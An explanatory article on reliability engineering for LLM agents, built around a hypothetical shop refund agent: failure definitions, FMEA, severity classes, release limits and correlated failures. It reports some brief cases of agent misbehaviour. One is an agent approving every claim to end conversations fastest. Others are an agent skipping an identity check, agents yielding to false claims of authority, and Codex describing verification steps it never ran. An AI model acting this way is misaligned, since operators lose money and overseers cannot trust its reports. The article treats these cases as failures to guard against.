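# Software engineering and operations practice for making AI systems robust before deployment

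## What an AI system consists of and which engineering practices carry over

Making an AI system robust before deployment means finding out how it behaves when something in it or around it goes wrong, and fixing any unacceptable behavior. Most of the methods are older than current AI and come from software engineering and the operations work that keeps online services running. Teams now apply them to products that use large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to write replies.

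According to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026), an LLM has no continuing loop of its own. It becomes an agent, a system that chooses and carries out actions over several steps, only when other software, called the harness, supplies memory and tools. An AI system consists of the model, its harness, the data and tools it uses, the permissions it holds and the people who oversee it.

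### One request through a refund agent

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs an agent that handles refund requests. The agent can read orders, issue refunds of up to $200, send email, and pass a case to staff. It uses a hosted model, which runs on another company's computers and which the shop rents access to. The agent handles 20,000 requests a month, so a fault that affects one request in a thousand affects 20 a month.

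Suppose a customer emails a shop to say that a $64 kettle arrived cracked. The harness first builds the model's input, called the context. It combines the shop's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools, and the email. Then it fetches the returns policy from a document store, a step called retrieval, and adds notes from the customer's earlier contacts, which are the agent's memory. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of harness design, assigns this work to a "context manager", the component that determines what reaches the model, when, and in what form.

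The harness sends the context over the network, and the model returns text that is either a final reply or a request to use a tool, here to look up the order. The harness parses the request, runs the lookup, appends the result to the context and calls the model again. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes much the same loop across mainstream harnesses. After each tool result, the harness also checks whether the context has grown too long and compresses it if so. The loop ends when the model returns a final reply.

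On the next pass, the model returns a request to refund $64. The agent's permissions cover refunds up to $200, so the harness calls the payment provider, which issues the refund. This is the first step that changes anything outside the conversation. A refund for a $350 coffee machine would instead go to a person, who would read the case and approve or refuse it. On one more pass, the model writes the email to the customer.

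### Faults, failures and robustness

Any of those steps can go wrong, and engineers distinguish the cause from the effect. The usual vocabulary comes from the 2004 paper *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, in which Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out definitions for the whole field. A failure is an event in which the service users receive departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

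Suppose the payment provider processes the kettle refund but its confirmation never arrives, so the harness sends the request again. The lost confirmation is an external fault. The retry code's inability to distinguish a lost request from a lost reply is an internal fault, which lay dormant until the first confirmation was lost. The duplicate refund record is the error, and the failure occurs when the customer receives $128. If a nightly check cancels the duplicate before the payout, the error does not lead to a failure.

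Avižienis and colleagues also count it as a failure when a system follows an inadequate specification. Engineers therefore need both verification, which checks whether the system has the properties its specification requires, and validation, which checks whether the specification is right. Testing that an agent never refunds more than $200 at once is verification. Noticing that one customer can collect $1,000 through five separate refunds is validation, because each refund follows the rule and the rule itself is inadequate.

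Robustness means keeping acceptable behaviour when inputs, surroundings or components depart from the normal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) frames it as whether a system degrades gracefully or fails abruptly. The paper considers tool outages, harmless changes in the environment (such as a database returning its columns in a new order) and rewordings of the same request. It treats robustness as independent of capability, which is how well the system does the task at all. Suppose one agent resolves 90% of cases normally and 45% when the order database is slow, while another resolves 70% and 68%. The second agent is less capable but more robust. It still resolves fewer cases overall unless the database is slow nearly half the time, so the argument for robustness often depends more on how much harm the failures do than on how many there are.

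Rabanser and colleagues found that, across 15 models, gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which includes robustness and consistency between runs. Those models predate the strongest ones of late 2026, so the gap may have changed.

Alignment, which Rabanser and colleagues leave out of their scope, is whether a system pursues what its developers and users intend. A refund agent might approve every claim under $200 because approval ends conversations fastest, and it might do so steadily through outages and garbled emails. It would be capable and robust but misaligned. Ordinary engineering can cap what such an agent costs the shop, but it does not change what the model pursues.

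### The disciplines involved

Four established disciplines apply to this work. Software engineering, a name that a NATO conference popularised in 1968, covers specifying, writing, testing and changing programs. System architecture covers how to divide a system into parts and what each part can rely on the others to do. Whether the $200 limit is a sentence in the system prompt or a check in code is a consequential architectural choice. IT governance determines who may make decisions about technology and who is accountable for them, such as who at the shop can raise the limit to $500. Service management covers running a service once people use it, including handling outages, user requests and planned changes. Much of its vocabulary comes from ITIL, a library of guidance that a British government agency began publishing in the late 1980s.

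Three newer movements span these practices. DevOps formed around a conference that the consultant Patrick Debois organised in Ghent in 2009. Under DevOps, the people who write software share responsibility for running it and automate the steps from a code change to the live service. Site reliability engineering began at Google in 2003, when Benjamin Treynor Sloss took charge of a team of seven engineers. It applies software methods to operations and sets numerical targets for reliability. MLOps developed in the mid-2010s, as companies moved machine learning from experiments into products and found that they had to version and monitor data and models as well as code. A company that rents its model and trains nothing applies that effort to prompts, retrieved documents and outputs instead.

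### What a learned component breaks

These practices depend heavily on someone being able to say what a program should do. The textbook chapter *Quality Assurance Basics* uses the example of a function that computes the next calendar date. A test can check that the function returns 1 February 2011 when given 31 January 2011. Nobody can write such a test for the right reply to an angry customer. Sculley, Holt and colleagues explain in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015) that developers need machine learning precisely where they cannot express the desired behaviour as program logic without relying on outside data. This is the reasoning behind the slogan "data is the new specification", which *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) discusses. Developers can still specify some of the behaviour, though. The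 rule "never refund the same order twice" is about as complete as a specification can be, and rules of that kind cover much of what could hurt the shop.

The model's outputs also vary between runs. On one run of the kettle email, it may ask for the returns policy before the refund, and on the next it may go straight to the refund. A single passing test therefore proves less than it does for the date function, and failures are harder to diagnose. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, describe Claude Research, an Anthropic system in which one agent assigns searches to others. Users complained that it missed readily available information. The developers could not tell whether bad queries, poor choice of sources or broken tools caused the problem until they added tracing, which records each step.

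An AI system also includes data that shapes its behaviour without a code change. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The model presents it as current, a technician follows it, and no single component appears to have failed. The same could happen at the shop if last year's returns policy were still in the document store. Search would work and the model would summarise the page accurately, but the agent would refuse refunds to customers entitled to them.

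Changes can also affect distant parts of a system. Sculley and colleagues called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They were describing trained models whose inputs interact, but prompts can behave similarly. *It's Not the Capability* (2026) gives a small example, comparing models under light, balanced and strict harness prompts. For two of the more capable models, 25 of the 26 failures under the heavier prompts were violations of the output format. The models understood the tasks but added explanatory prose where the harness expected none. A developer who tightened the instructions to improve quality would see the resulting failures in the parser.

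A much larger case involved Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026, after users had complained for about two months that its work had got worse. Willison (2026), summarising Anthropic's own account, reported that the cause was three problems in the harness rather than the models. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, when a user returned to a session that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it on every later turn as well, which made the agent seem forgetful. Another change added a single instruction to the system prompt on April 16, telling the model to be less wordy. Anthropic removed it on April 20 after finding that, together with other prompt changes, it hurt coding quality.

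Neither internal use nor Anthropic's evaluations reproduced the problems at first. According to InfoQ (2026), staff used different builds from customers, the caching bug appeared only in stale sessions, and the evaluations were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. If a similar drop led the shop to mishandle another 3% of its cases, that would be 600 more a month.

### Whether software practice transfers

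*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) argues that AI systems disrupt nearly all the premises of classical safety assurance. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while AI systems keep changing through retraining, fresh data and new tools. Arguments that trace each behaviour to a well-understood component also no longer fully work. The paper claims only that traditional logic is insufficient on its own, so its argument does not rule out applying some software practice to AI.

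Most of an AI system is still ordinary code. Sculley and colleagues guessed that a mature machine-learning system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agent harnesses, nearly all for coding, which range from about 5,000 lines to about 1.1 million. Most of the code in the production systems serves safety, user experience and extensibility. However, line counts are weak evidence about where failures come from. The smallest harness has a core of roughly 100 lines, and its reported benchmark scores are in the same range as those of far larger ones.

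Records of actual problems are better evidence. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified about 57,780 development records from 30 open-source agents and found that 45.3% concerned the harness. That share is hard to interpret because developers who cannot retrain the model will naturally log work on what they can change.

*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test. It classifies 3,037 well-discussed bug reports from four agent projects, all for bugs whose reproduction involved a model call, by whether the bug depended on a particular response from the model. Only 255 (8.4%) did. The other 2,782 included familiar network and streaming problems.

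That figure probably overstates how well existing practices carry over, because people report software that visibly misbehaves but may never notice a plausible wrong answer. Even among the 255, the largest group was 108 silent errors, where the agent seemed to run normally but the result was wrong. In one report, OpenAI's Codex agent described a series of verification steps, but the harness had no record of the tool calls. Similarly, the refund agent might send an email confirming a refund that nobody issued. Tests of the harness code alone could easily miss this error, but ordinary code that compares the email with the payment log would catch it.

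Engineers also have long experience building dependable systems from undependable parts, as *Teaching Software Engineering for AI-Enabled Systems* (2020) argues. For example, banks keep their books balanced even though disks fail and networks drop messages. The general method is fault tolerance, which means detecting an error and recovering from it before it becomes a failure. This method requires backup parts to fail independently, a condition that is harder to meet with learned components. If two checkers each miss one bad refund in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same bad refund one time in 10,000. But two copies of the same model tend to miss the same refunds, and Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying reliabilities in such cases.

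The practices therefore carry over, but some of their assumptions change. Horneman, Mellinger and Ozkaya gave the US Department of Defense much the same advice in *AI Engineering* in 2019. They wrote that an AI system is a software-intensive system and that established principles apply, but that some concerns become more important, above all uncertainty in the components and parts that change at different speeds. For the refund agent, the division is roughly as follows.

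| Part | Practice that already fits | What the learned component changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier agreements, fixed versions | No complete specification; answers vary between runs |
| Harness | Code review, automated tests, version control | The code must cope with any text the model returns |
| Retrieval and memory | Data checks, expiry dates | A stale passage leads to a fluent wrong answer |
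| Tools | Interface contracts, timeouts, retries | Calls arrive in orders and with values nobody planned |
| Permissions | Access only to what the job needs | Limits must hold when the model's output is wrong |
| Human review | Staffing, training, procedures | Reviewers may trust a well-written case too readily |

It is less certain how well the adapted practices work in live service. Ge and colleagues surveyed 355 papers and found that controlled evaluations were common, but evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation was more limited. Testing had received the most research, and requirements (deciding what the system should do) had received the least.

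## Defining failure, operating conditions and the standard for release

Before anyone can test the refund agent, the shop has to decide what counts as a failure. "The agent should handle refunds accurately" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify whether the agent has failed if it approves the right refund but the harness pays it twice, or if it refuses a doubtful claim that most staff would have paid.

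Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is valid only with a definition of failure, an operating envelope (the users, inputs, tools and conditions for which the claim holds) and evidence. The claim "Our agent is 98% reliable" lacks all three. For an agent that handles returns, a testable version would specify the kinds of request, the model version and the returns policy in force, define a wrong outcome, and give the share of wrong outcomes in a recorded test.

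Defining failure and operating conditions is harder for agents than for older machinery, as Rabanser and colleagues explain. Classical reliability is the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a given period under given conditions. But an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, people can ask it almost anything, and the software and data around it keep changing. This is less of a problem for a shop's refund agent than for a general assistant, because the shop chooses the agent's tools and has a written policy.

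### What counts as a failure

Tests need an oracle, a means of deciding whether the observed behaviour was right. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) points out that correctness for an agent is often a range of acceptable behaviour rather than one expected output. The shop can avoid much of this difficulty by specifying the decision and the payment instead of the wording. Many replies to the owner of the cracked kettle would be good, but the policy supports one decision, and the payment log should show one payment of $64.

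Other requirements are rules that must hold on every run. Rabanser and colleagues wrote several for τ-bench, a test in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. An agent breaks a rule if it refunds more than the customer paid, opens an account for someone who has given only a name, cancels a booking nobody asked it to cancel, or makes an exception because a customer pleads or falsely claims authority. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across the models. Most of these rules would apply to the refund agent with little change, and ordinary code can check those about amounts.

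When no rule settles a case, the shop needs past requests for which experienced staff have recorded the right decision. Those records also need checking. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24, including incorrect expected answers and ambiguous specifications. Accuracy was markedly higher on the clean tasks, so some of the apparent failures were caused by mistakes in the test.

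An AI system that takes a forbidden step has failed even if the outcome is right. In one of Rabanser and colleagues' examples, an airline agent changes a booking correctly but skips the identity check because the caller volunteered a booking reference. The caller was the account holder, so no harm followed, but anyone who guessed a reference could bypass the check in the same way. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe tool use as failures alongside wrong answers. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, records safety violations separately from how a run ended, and a violation detected by a fixed rule stands even if the model acting as judge disagrees.

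Pan and colleagues go further and count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid. The shop would struggle to apply this standard because, as Pan and colleagues also warn, a model's written reasoning may be an after-the-fact account. The shop could instead require steps that leave a record, such as an identity check and a lookup of the current policy before any refund.

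Refusing a refund is correct when the policy forbids payment. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system that lacks support for a conclusion passes the case to a person. However, an agent that passed all 20,000 monthly requests to staff would be useless, even though it would never pay a wrong refund. The shop therefore counts a refusal or handover as a success only if the policy or missing facts justified it, and as a wrong outcome otherwise.

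A count of the failures that are easiest to observe can miss serious ones. Pan and colleagues use the example of companies testing self-driving cars in California, which report each disengagement, when a car leaves autonomous mode. They caution that this count misses dangerous driving when nobody took over. Counting complaints would give the shop the same problem, because a customer who receives $128 for a $64 kettle may not complain. Counts also need to be divided by the amount of use. From December 2017 to November 2019, Waymo had 224 disengagements and Zoox had 58, but Waymo's cars drove so much further that its rate per mile was about a seventh of Zoox's.

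### The operating envelope and the evidence

The refund agent's envelope could cover emailed requests from customers with an order on record, refunds of up to $200, one version of the model and harness, and the current returns policy. It should include common problems, such as a slow order database, a lost payment confirmation or a customer who lies about what arrived. Without them, the standard would be easier to meet, but the shop would learn little about how the agent performs in live service. Requests from outside the envelope will still arrive, so the shop also has to specify what happens to them. For example, if a customer writes that a kettle gave them an electric shock, the case goes to a person.

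Evidence applies only to the configuration that produced it. Pan and colleagues call for retesting the affected parts whenever a prompt, policy, model or tool changes. The choice of model alone can change results greatly. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economic settings and found rule violation rates from 2.7% to 54.6%. GLM-5, the model with the lowest rate, had a 41.7% violation rate on privacy, so a good result on one requirement is weak evidence about another.

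### Listing failures before they happen

The shop also needs a list of the ways failures could happen. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), long used in aerospace, car-making and medical devices, produces one by working forward from the ways each part of a system could fail to the consequences. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) contrasts it with fault tree analysis, which starts from an undesired event, such as a customer receiving two refunds, and works back to its causes.

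Quality Digest (2020) describes the procedure in a 2019 handbook from the American and German car industries. The team sets the scope, breaks the process into steps and writes down each step's purpose. The failure mode is the opposite of that purpose. If a step is meant to "pay the approved amount once", its failure modes include paying twice, paying the wrong amount and not paying at all.

For each failure mode, the team records the possible causes, the effects, the signal that would reveal the failure, and the controls that prevent it or limit the damage. The team strengthens weak controls, rates the risks again and updates the document when the process changes. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* specifies a multidisciplinary team, which for the shop would mean people from payments and customer service as well as developers. Language models can draft the entries, but *AI- and Ontology-Based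 Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) reports that their risk ratings are inconsistent and need human checking.

Pan and colleagues look for failure modes in AI systems at four levels. In a component failure, a single part fails, as when the model misreads $64 as $46. In an operating-loop failure, each output may look plausible but the sequence goes wrong, as when the agent relies on an old note about a customer and skips the order lookup. Failures of agent conduct are actions outside the agent's authority, such as sending one customer another customer's address. Network and governance failures arise between agents or in their oversight. For example, the shop might extend its returns period without making anyone responsible for updating the agent's documents.

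Part of the refund agent's FMEA might look like this:

| Failure mode and level | Cause | Effect | Detection signal | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent applies a superseded refund policy (component) | Last year's page is still in the document store | Entitled customers get refusals | Policy version in the log is out of date | Expiry dates; search covers only current pages |
| Harness pays a refund twice (operating loop) | Confirmation is lost and the harness retries | Customer receives $128 for a $64 kettle | Two payments for one item | Same reference number on every retry, so the provider ignores repeats |
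| Email confirms a refund that nobody paid (operating loop) | Model writes the email without calling the payment tool | Customer waits for money that never comes | Email has no match in the payment log | Harness sends confirmations only after payment |
| Agent pays a claim the policy forbids (agent conduct) | Customer falsely says a manager approved it | Unauthorised loss of up to $200 | No approval on file | Code checks eligibility and approval before payment |
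| Staff approve a bad $350 refund (network and governance) | Agent's summary omits that the customer already has a replacement | Shop pays for the same fault twice | Spot checks against the full record | Reviewer sees the order record beside the summary |

The levels can overlap in one incident. The duplicate refund, which does not involve the model, starts in the operating loop, but it also moves money that nobody authorised, and it goes unnoticed if no one is responsible for reconciling the accounts.

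Established fields show a similar pattern. In *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance*, Emert, Vallhagen Dahlgren and colleagues (2026) analysed 44 failure modes in proton therapy, a cancer treatment, and traced 33 to people, procedures, communication or the way staff and systems interact. However, an FMEA covers one failure mode at a time, so it can miss failures that happen only when two things go wrong together.

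### Severity classes

*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts four severity classes from MIL-STD-882E, a US military safety standard, and assigns a response to each.

| Class | Meaning | Example at the shop | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Compromises the whole process | Agent pays every claim it receives | Stop automatic refunds and escalate |
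| Critical | Result is materially wrong | Duplicate refund | A person reviews it before anyone relies on it |
| Marginal | Result is degraded but usable | Correct refund, confusing email | Periodic sampling |
| Negligible | Little practical effect | Odd greeting | Automatic handling, or none |

A wrong statement can be critical even if the agent moves no money. Rabanser and colleagues recount how Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline later refused the claim, and a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's statement and ordered it to pay damages.

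Failures in the same class can differ in how often the shop can accept them. A wrongful refusal and an overpayment are both materially wrong, but the shop can reverse a refusal by paying later, while recovering an overpayment depends on the customer.

### Ranking the failures

Teams traditionally use the risk priority number to decide which failure modes to fix first. They rate severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. If the shop rates disclosure of a customer's address at 9, 2 and 4, and an odd greeting at 2, 9 and 4, both score 72.

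The tie comes from doing invalid arithmetic on ordinal ratings, which give an order but not a distance. An 8 is worse than a 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. According to Quality Digest, older car-industry manuals gave an occurrence rating of 10 to failures that were at least 50% likely, and a 1 to those that happened at most once in 1.5 million opportunities. A rating of 10 is ten times a rating of 1, but the probability it represents is at least 750,000 times as high.

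Wheeler's *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (2011) dismisses the numbers as nonsense. The 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different scores, and a score of 360 can describe either a dangerous vehicle defect or a cosmetic one. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) presents typical security risk scales on which two scenarios with equal scores can differ in actual risk by a factor of almost a thousand.

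The detection rating is also a problem. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) questions whether a hazard becomes less severe because someone can detect it. At the shop, that depends on timing. A check that finds a duplicate before the payout prevents the loss, but a monthly report finds it after the money has been paid.

Emert and colleagues accept the main criticisms and cite a study in which scores varied by an order of magnitude, even among experienced assessors. They still defend a narrower use of the number, in which a team scores one process with and without a control, using the same rules each time, and looks at the broad pattern of change. The team should not read much into the rank of a single failure mode or set a universal cutoff.

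For most teams, it is simpler to sort failure modes by severity, then occurrence, then detection, as Wheeler recommends. The 2019 handbook similarly replaced the risk priority number with an "action priority" that gives severity the most weight. SAE International (2021) introduced action priority in its FMEA standard, J1739.

The handbook also links ratings to the type of control. A control that relies on people following instructions cannot receive the best occurrence rating, and human inspection cannot receive a detection rating better than 6. An instruction in a system prompt resembles these weaker controls because the model may not follow it, so a $200 limit in the payment code should receive a better rating.

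### Why an average is not enough

Where the shop has actual probabilities and dollar losses, it can validly multiply those instead of ranks, because they are true quantities. Pan and colleagues estimate risk as the probability of a violation times the expected severity if one occurs. If 1% of requests each cost the shop $10, the expected loss is $0.10 per request, or $2,000 a month.

Expected loss can still mislead. A fault that occurs once in a million requests and costs $100,000, such as a leak of the customer list, also has an expected loss of $0.10 per request. At the shop's volume it would happen about once in four years, so a month's trial would almost certainly miss it. Pan and colleagues warn that agent failures often consist of many harmless ones and a few catastrophes.

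Average success rates also hide rare harm. Boston and colleagues describe a system with 87% mean accuracy that could be dependable on routine work yet fail unpredictably on the complex cases that carry the most risk. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason, but their separate safety score is also an average. It gives a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25 and a high-severity violation a weight of 1, so four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation.

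With a separate limit on severe failures, a system cannot make up for exceeding that limit by performing well on minor failures. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses such a limit as P(C > τ) ≤ ε, where C is the cost of a failure, τ is the cost above which a failure counts as severe, and ε is the highest acceptable probability of a severe failure.

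### The refund agent's release standard

The shop sets two limits, which apply throughout the operating envelope:

- At most 2% of requests end in a wrong outcome.
- At most 1 in 1,000 refunds is unauthorised or of the wrong amount.

A wrong outcome is any decision, payment or statement to the customer that the policy does not support, including an unjustified refusal or handover. An outcome is also wrong if the agent skipped a required check. A refund is unauthorised if the policy or the agent's permissions do not allow it, as with the second payment for the kettle. An unauthorised refund counts against both limits.

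The first limit is based on the staff time needed to correct mistakes. It allows 400 wrong outcomes a month, which at 15 minutes each would take 100 hours to correct, about what the shop in this example can spare. The shop should also check how often its staff make mistakes on the same kinds of request. If they get 1% wrong, an agent that only just meets the limit would double the errors, and the savings would have to justify that.

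The second limit is based on the money at stake. Even if every request led to a refund, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 20 bad refunds a month, and the $200 cap would keep the loss to $4,000. With the 2% limit alone, all 400 permitted errors could be bad refunds, costing up to $80,000. Neither limit makes a leak of customer data acceptable. Leaks should be rarer than a test can measure, so the shop has to restrict which records the agent can read.

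Safety standards in other industries also tie limits to consequences. Rabanser and colleagues cite aviation's target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Agents have no equivalent scale, and Huo and colleagues say each project must judge what failure thresholds are acceptable. That judgement depends partly on how much the agent does alone. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks may be a useful assistant but unacceptable without supervision. The shop could therefore tolerate more errors when the agent only advises on a $350 refund, provided that the person who decides usually catches them.

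The shop should agree on the limits and their exact wording before testing. Testing a limit as low as 1 in 1,000 will take thousands of refunds. "Under 0.1% errors" doesn't specify whether the percentage is of requests or refunds. Fifteen bad refunds in a month would be 0.075% of 20,000 requests, but 0.15% of refunds if only 10,000 of those requests led to one. "No serious errors" leaves "serious" undefined until the results are in, when a team eager to release has a reason to define it narrowly. "An average refund error below $1" would let a $64 overpayment to one customer cancel out a $64 underpayment to another.

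## Finding weaknesses in connected systems

An FMEA can also miss failures that start in one service and cause damage in another. The refund agent runs this risk because the shop controls only some of the software the agent needs. One outside company hosts the model, another processes the payments and a third delivers the email. Each has many other customers and changes its service on its own schedule.

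### Systems of systems

Engineers call such an arrangement a system of systems. The phrase had no agreed meaning when Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, proposed two criteria. The components must have operational independence, meaning each could still do useful work if separated from the others. They must also have managerial independence, meaning their owners actually run them for their own purposes. Size and distance don't matter. An air defence network qualifies if its radars, missile batteries and command centres operate independently, but a single missile doesn't, however complex, because its motor and body have no separate use.

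By these criteria, the shop's harness and system prompt belong to one ordinary system, since the shop controls both and neither is much use alone. The model provider, payment provider and email company meet both criteria. An agent that uses tools on other companies' servers, or hands work to other companies' agents, depends on additional independent owners.

The classification matters because it determines what the shop can control. Maier traced many development problems to teams that believed they had more control over the whole system than they did. The model's provider can retire a version or lower a usage limit whether or not the shop is ready. A developer at the shop might overlook this and treat the model like a code library, which stays the same until someone upgrades it. Maier concluded that when nobody has direct control, the architecture is largely the standards the parts use to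 communicate. Most of what the shop can design and check is therefore at the connections between parts.

### Drawing the dependency map

The shop can find those connections by following one request from the customer's email to the refund and writing down everything it touches. For each dependency, the team records who can change it, what data passes through it, what the agent may do there and which suppliers it relies on. The suppliers are usually hardest to find because they rarely appear in the shop's own code, so someone has to read contracts and status pages, or ask.

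| Dependency | Who can change it | What passes through | What the agent may do | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Model provider | Context out, text back | Send customer data in the context | Cloud region A |
| Order database, with returns policy | Shop's IT team | Orders, policy text | Read every order | Shop's server |
| Payment provider | Payment provider | Refund requests, confirmations | Refund up to $200 | Provider's data centres |
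| Outgoing email | Email company | Replies to customers | Write to any address | Cloud region A |
| Staff review queue | Customer service manager | Case summaries, decisions | Add cases | Shop's server |

This map shows two weaknesses. The agent can read every order and email any address. Neither permission looks alarming on its own row, but together they mean that a mix-up between cases could send one customer's details to another. The model and the email service also share a cloud region (a group of data centres in one area), so a single outage could stop both.

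Next, the team traces how each failure would spread. It assumes that one dependency fails, then asks what the next part will receive, what that part will do and whether anyone will notice. It repeats these questions for each affected part until the failure stops spreading or reaches a customer.

Suppose outgoing email fails for an afternoon. The agent refunds the $64 kettle, but the customer never gets the confirmation and writes again that evening. The order database copies payments from the payment provider only once a night, so the agent sees no refund on the order and refunds the kettle again. The shop already uses one reference number for every retry to prevent duplicates, but the harness treats the second message as a new request and creates a new number. Tracing the effects of the outage in this way suggests that the payment code should look for earlier refunds by order instead of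 by request.

Messages can also cause trouble even when they arrive. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of communication faults based on 31 standards, specifications and earlier studies. From the receiver's side, a message may be late, missing, incomplete, repeated or out of date. Its content may have changed or been attached to the wrong task, or it may break the agreed format. The team can check every connection for these faults. For example, if a payment confirmation were attached to the wrong case, the agent would promise a customer money that belongs to someone else.

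In an interface mismatch, two components each work as designed but interpret the same message differently. If the harness sends "64" to mean dollars and the payment provider reads it as cents, the customer receives 64 cents. One test payment would expose that error, but a subtler mismatch could last for months. For example, the warehouse might mark an order "returned" when the customer prints a shipping label, while the agent takes the word to mean the item has arrived. Agents make such mismatches harder to find because much of what they exchange is free text, which has no fixed format to check it against.

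### Outages, retries and delays

Availability is the share of time that a service works. Suppose the model is available 99.5% of the time, and the order database, payment provider and email service 99.9% each. If a request needs all four and their outages are unrelated, the combined availability is:

0.995 × 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 0.992

The combined availability is about 99.2%, or 5.7 hours of downtime in 30 days. If 20,000 requests were spread evenly over the month, about 160 would arrive while something was down. The model alone accounts for 3.6 of those hours. Raising its availability to 99.9% would cut the total to 2.9 hours, so the shop gains most by improving the weakest service.

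Assuming unrelated outages does little harm in this calculation, because even in the worst case, where outages never overlap, the total would be just under 5.8 hours. But this kind of worst-case bound is useful only when every part is very reliable. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that it often guarantees nothing for agents. For example, if four agents each succeed 75% of the time and their failures never overlap, no task would get through all four.

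A refund request can usually wait a few hours, so the software's reaction to an outage may matter more than the outage itself. A cascade is a failure that spreads because each part's response to a problem strains another part. Retries are a common cause. Suppose the library that calls the model makes up to three attempts, the harness runs a failed step up to three times, and the job queue starts a failed case up to three times. Each setting looks reasonable, but together they allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls instead of one.

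When many clients retry their requests to a struggling service, they create a retry storm. The extra traffic arrives when the service is least able to handle it, and may keep the service down after the original fault has gone. The shop's roughly 28 requests an hour wouldn't overwhelm a model provider, but retries could use up the shop's own quota, so the team needs to count attempts at every layer. Remedies such as circuit breakers, which suspend calls to a failing service, come later in the design.

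Retries can also repeat work. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, duplicates that came from retries consistently reached agents. Duplicated network packets never reached an agent directly as duplicate messages, because lower layers of the network software handle them.

A short delay in one step can slow a multi-agent system by much more than the delay itself. Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, added one second to a single step in ChatDev, a system in which several agents design, write and test a program. They ran 30 tasks five times under each condition. On average, delaying one model call lengthened the run by 48 seconds, and delaying one message between agents lengthened it by 59 seconds. In a simple two-agent demonstration, the same delays added only 1.1 and 1.3 seconds.

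The ChatDev medians were much lower, at about 14 and 7 seconds, so a few very long runs probably produced most of the effect. ChatDev's run times also vary without any injected delay, so some of the extra time may have been due to chance. A team should still measure how long whole jobs take when one step is slow, because a timeout based on that step's delay could be far too short.

### Single points of failure and common causes

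A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops the whole system. A refund can't be completed if any of the four services or the harness fails, so each of them is a single point of failure. A backup is the obvious remedy, but it helps less the more often it fails at the same time as the original.

Suppose the shop rents a second model from another company, also available 99.5% of the time. If the two models' outages are unrelated, both will be down for about one minute a month. But if both companies use cloud region A, and that region is down 0.1% of the time, the shop will have no model for at least 43 minutes a month. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Shared information can also be a common cause. If the agent and a second agent that checks its work both read last year's returns policy, the second will approve the first's unjustified refusals, whichever models they use.

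Correlation matters much more for checkers than for a chain of services. Suppose two checkers each miss a share *p* of wrong refunds, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. The share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* at 10%, the results for 400 wrong refunds are:

| Correlation between misses | Share both miss | Wrong refunds that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 4 |
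| 0.5 | 5.5% | 22 |
| 1 (identical) | 10% | 40 |

If two checkers' failures have a correlation of 1, the second checker adds nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this correlation in real agents. In their main experiment, one agent handed work to another, and fixed rules rather than a model determined whether each had failed. When both agents used the same model, Mistral Small, the first failed on 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the second on 37.2%. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. Both actually failed on 36.3%, a correlation of 0.92. When at least one agent failed, both did 90% of the time.

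Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's work. The same-model pairs still failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, so mistakes by the first agent spoiling the second agent's input can't fully explain the pattern.

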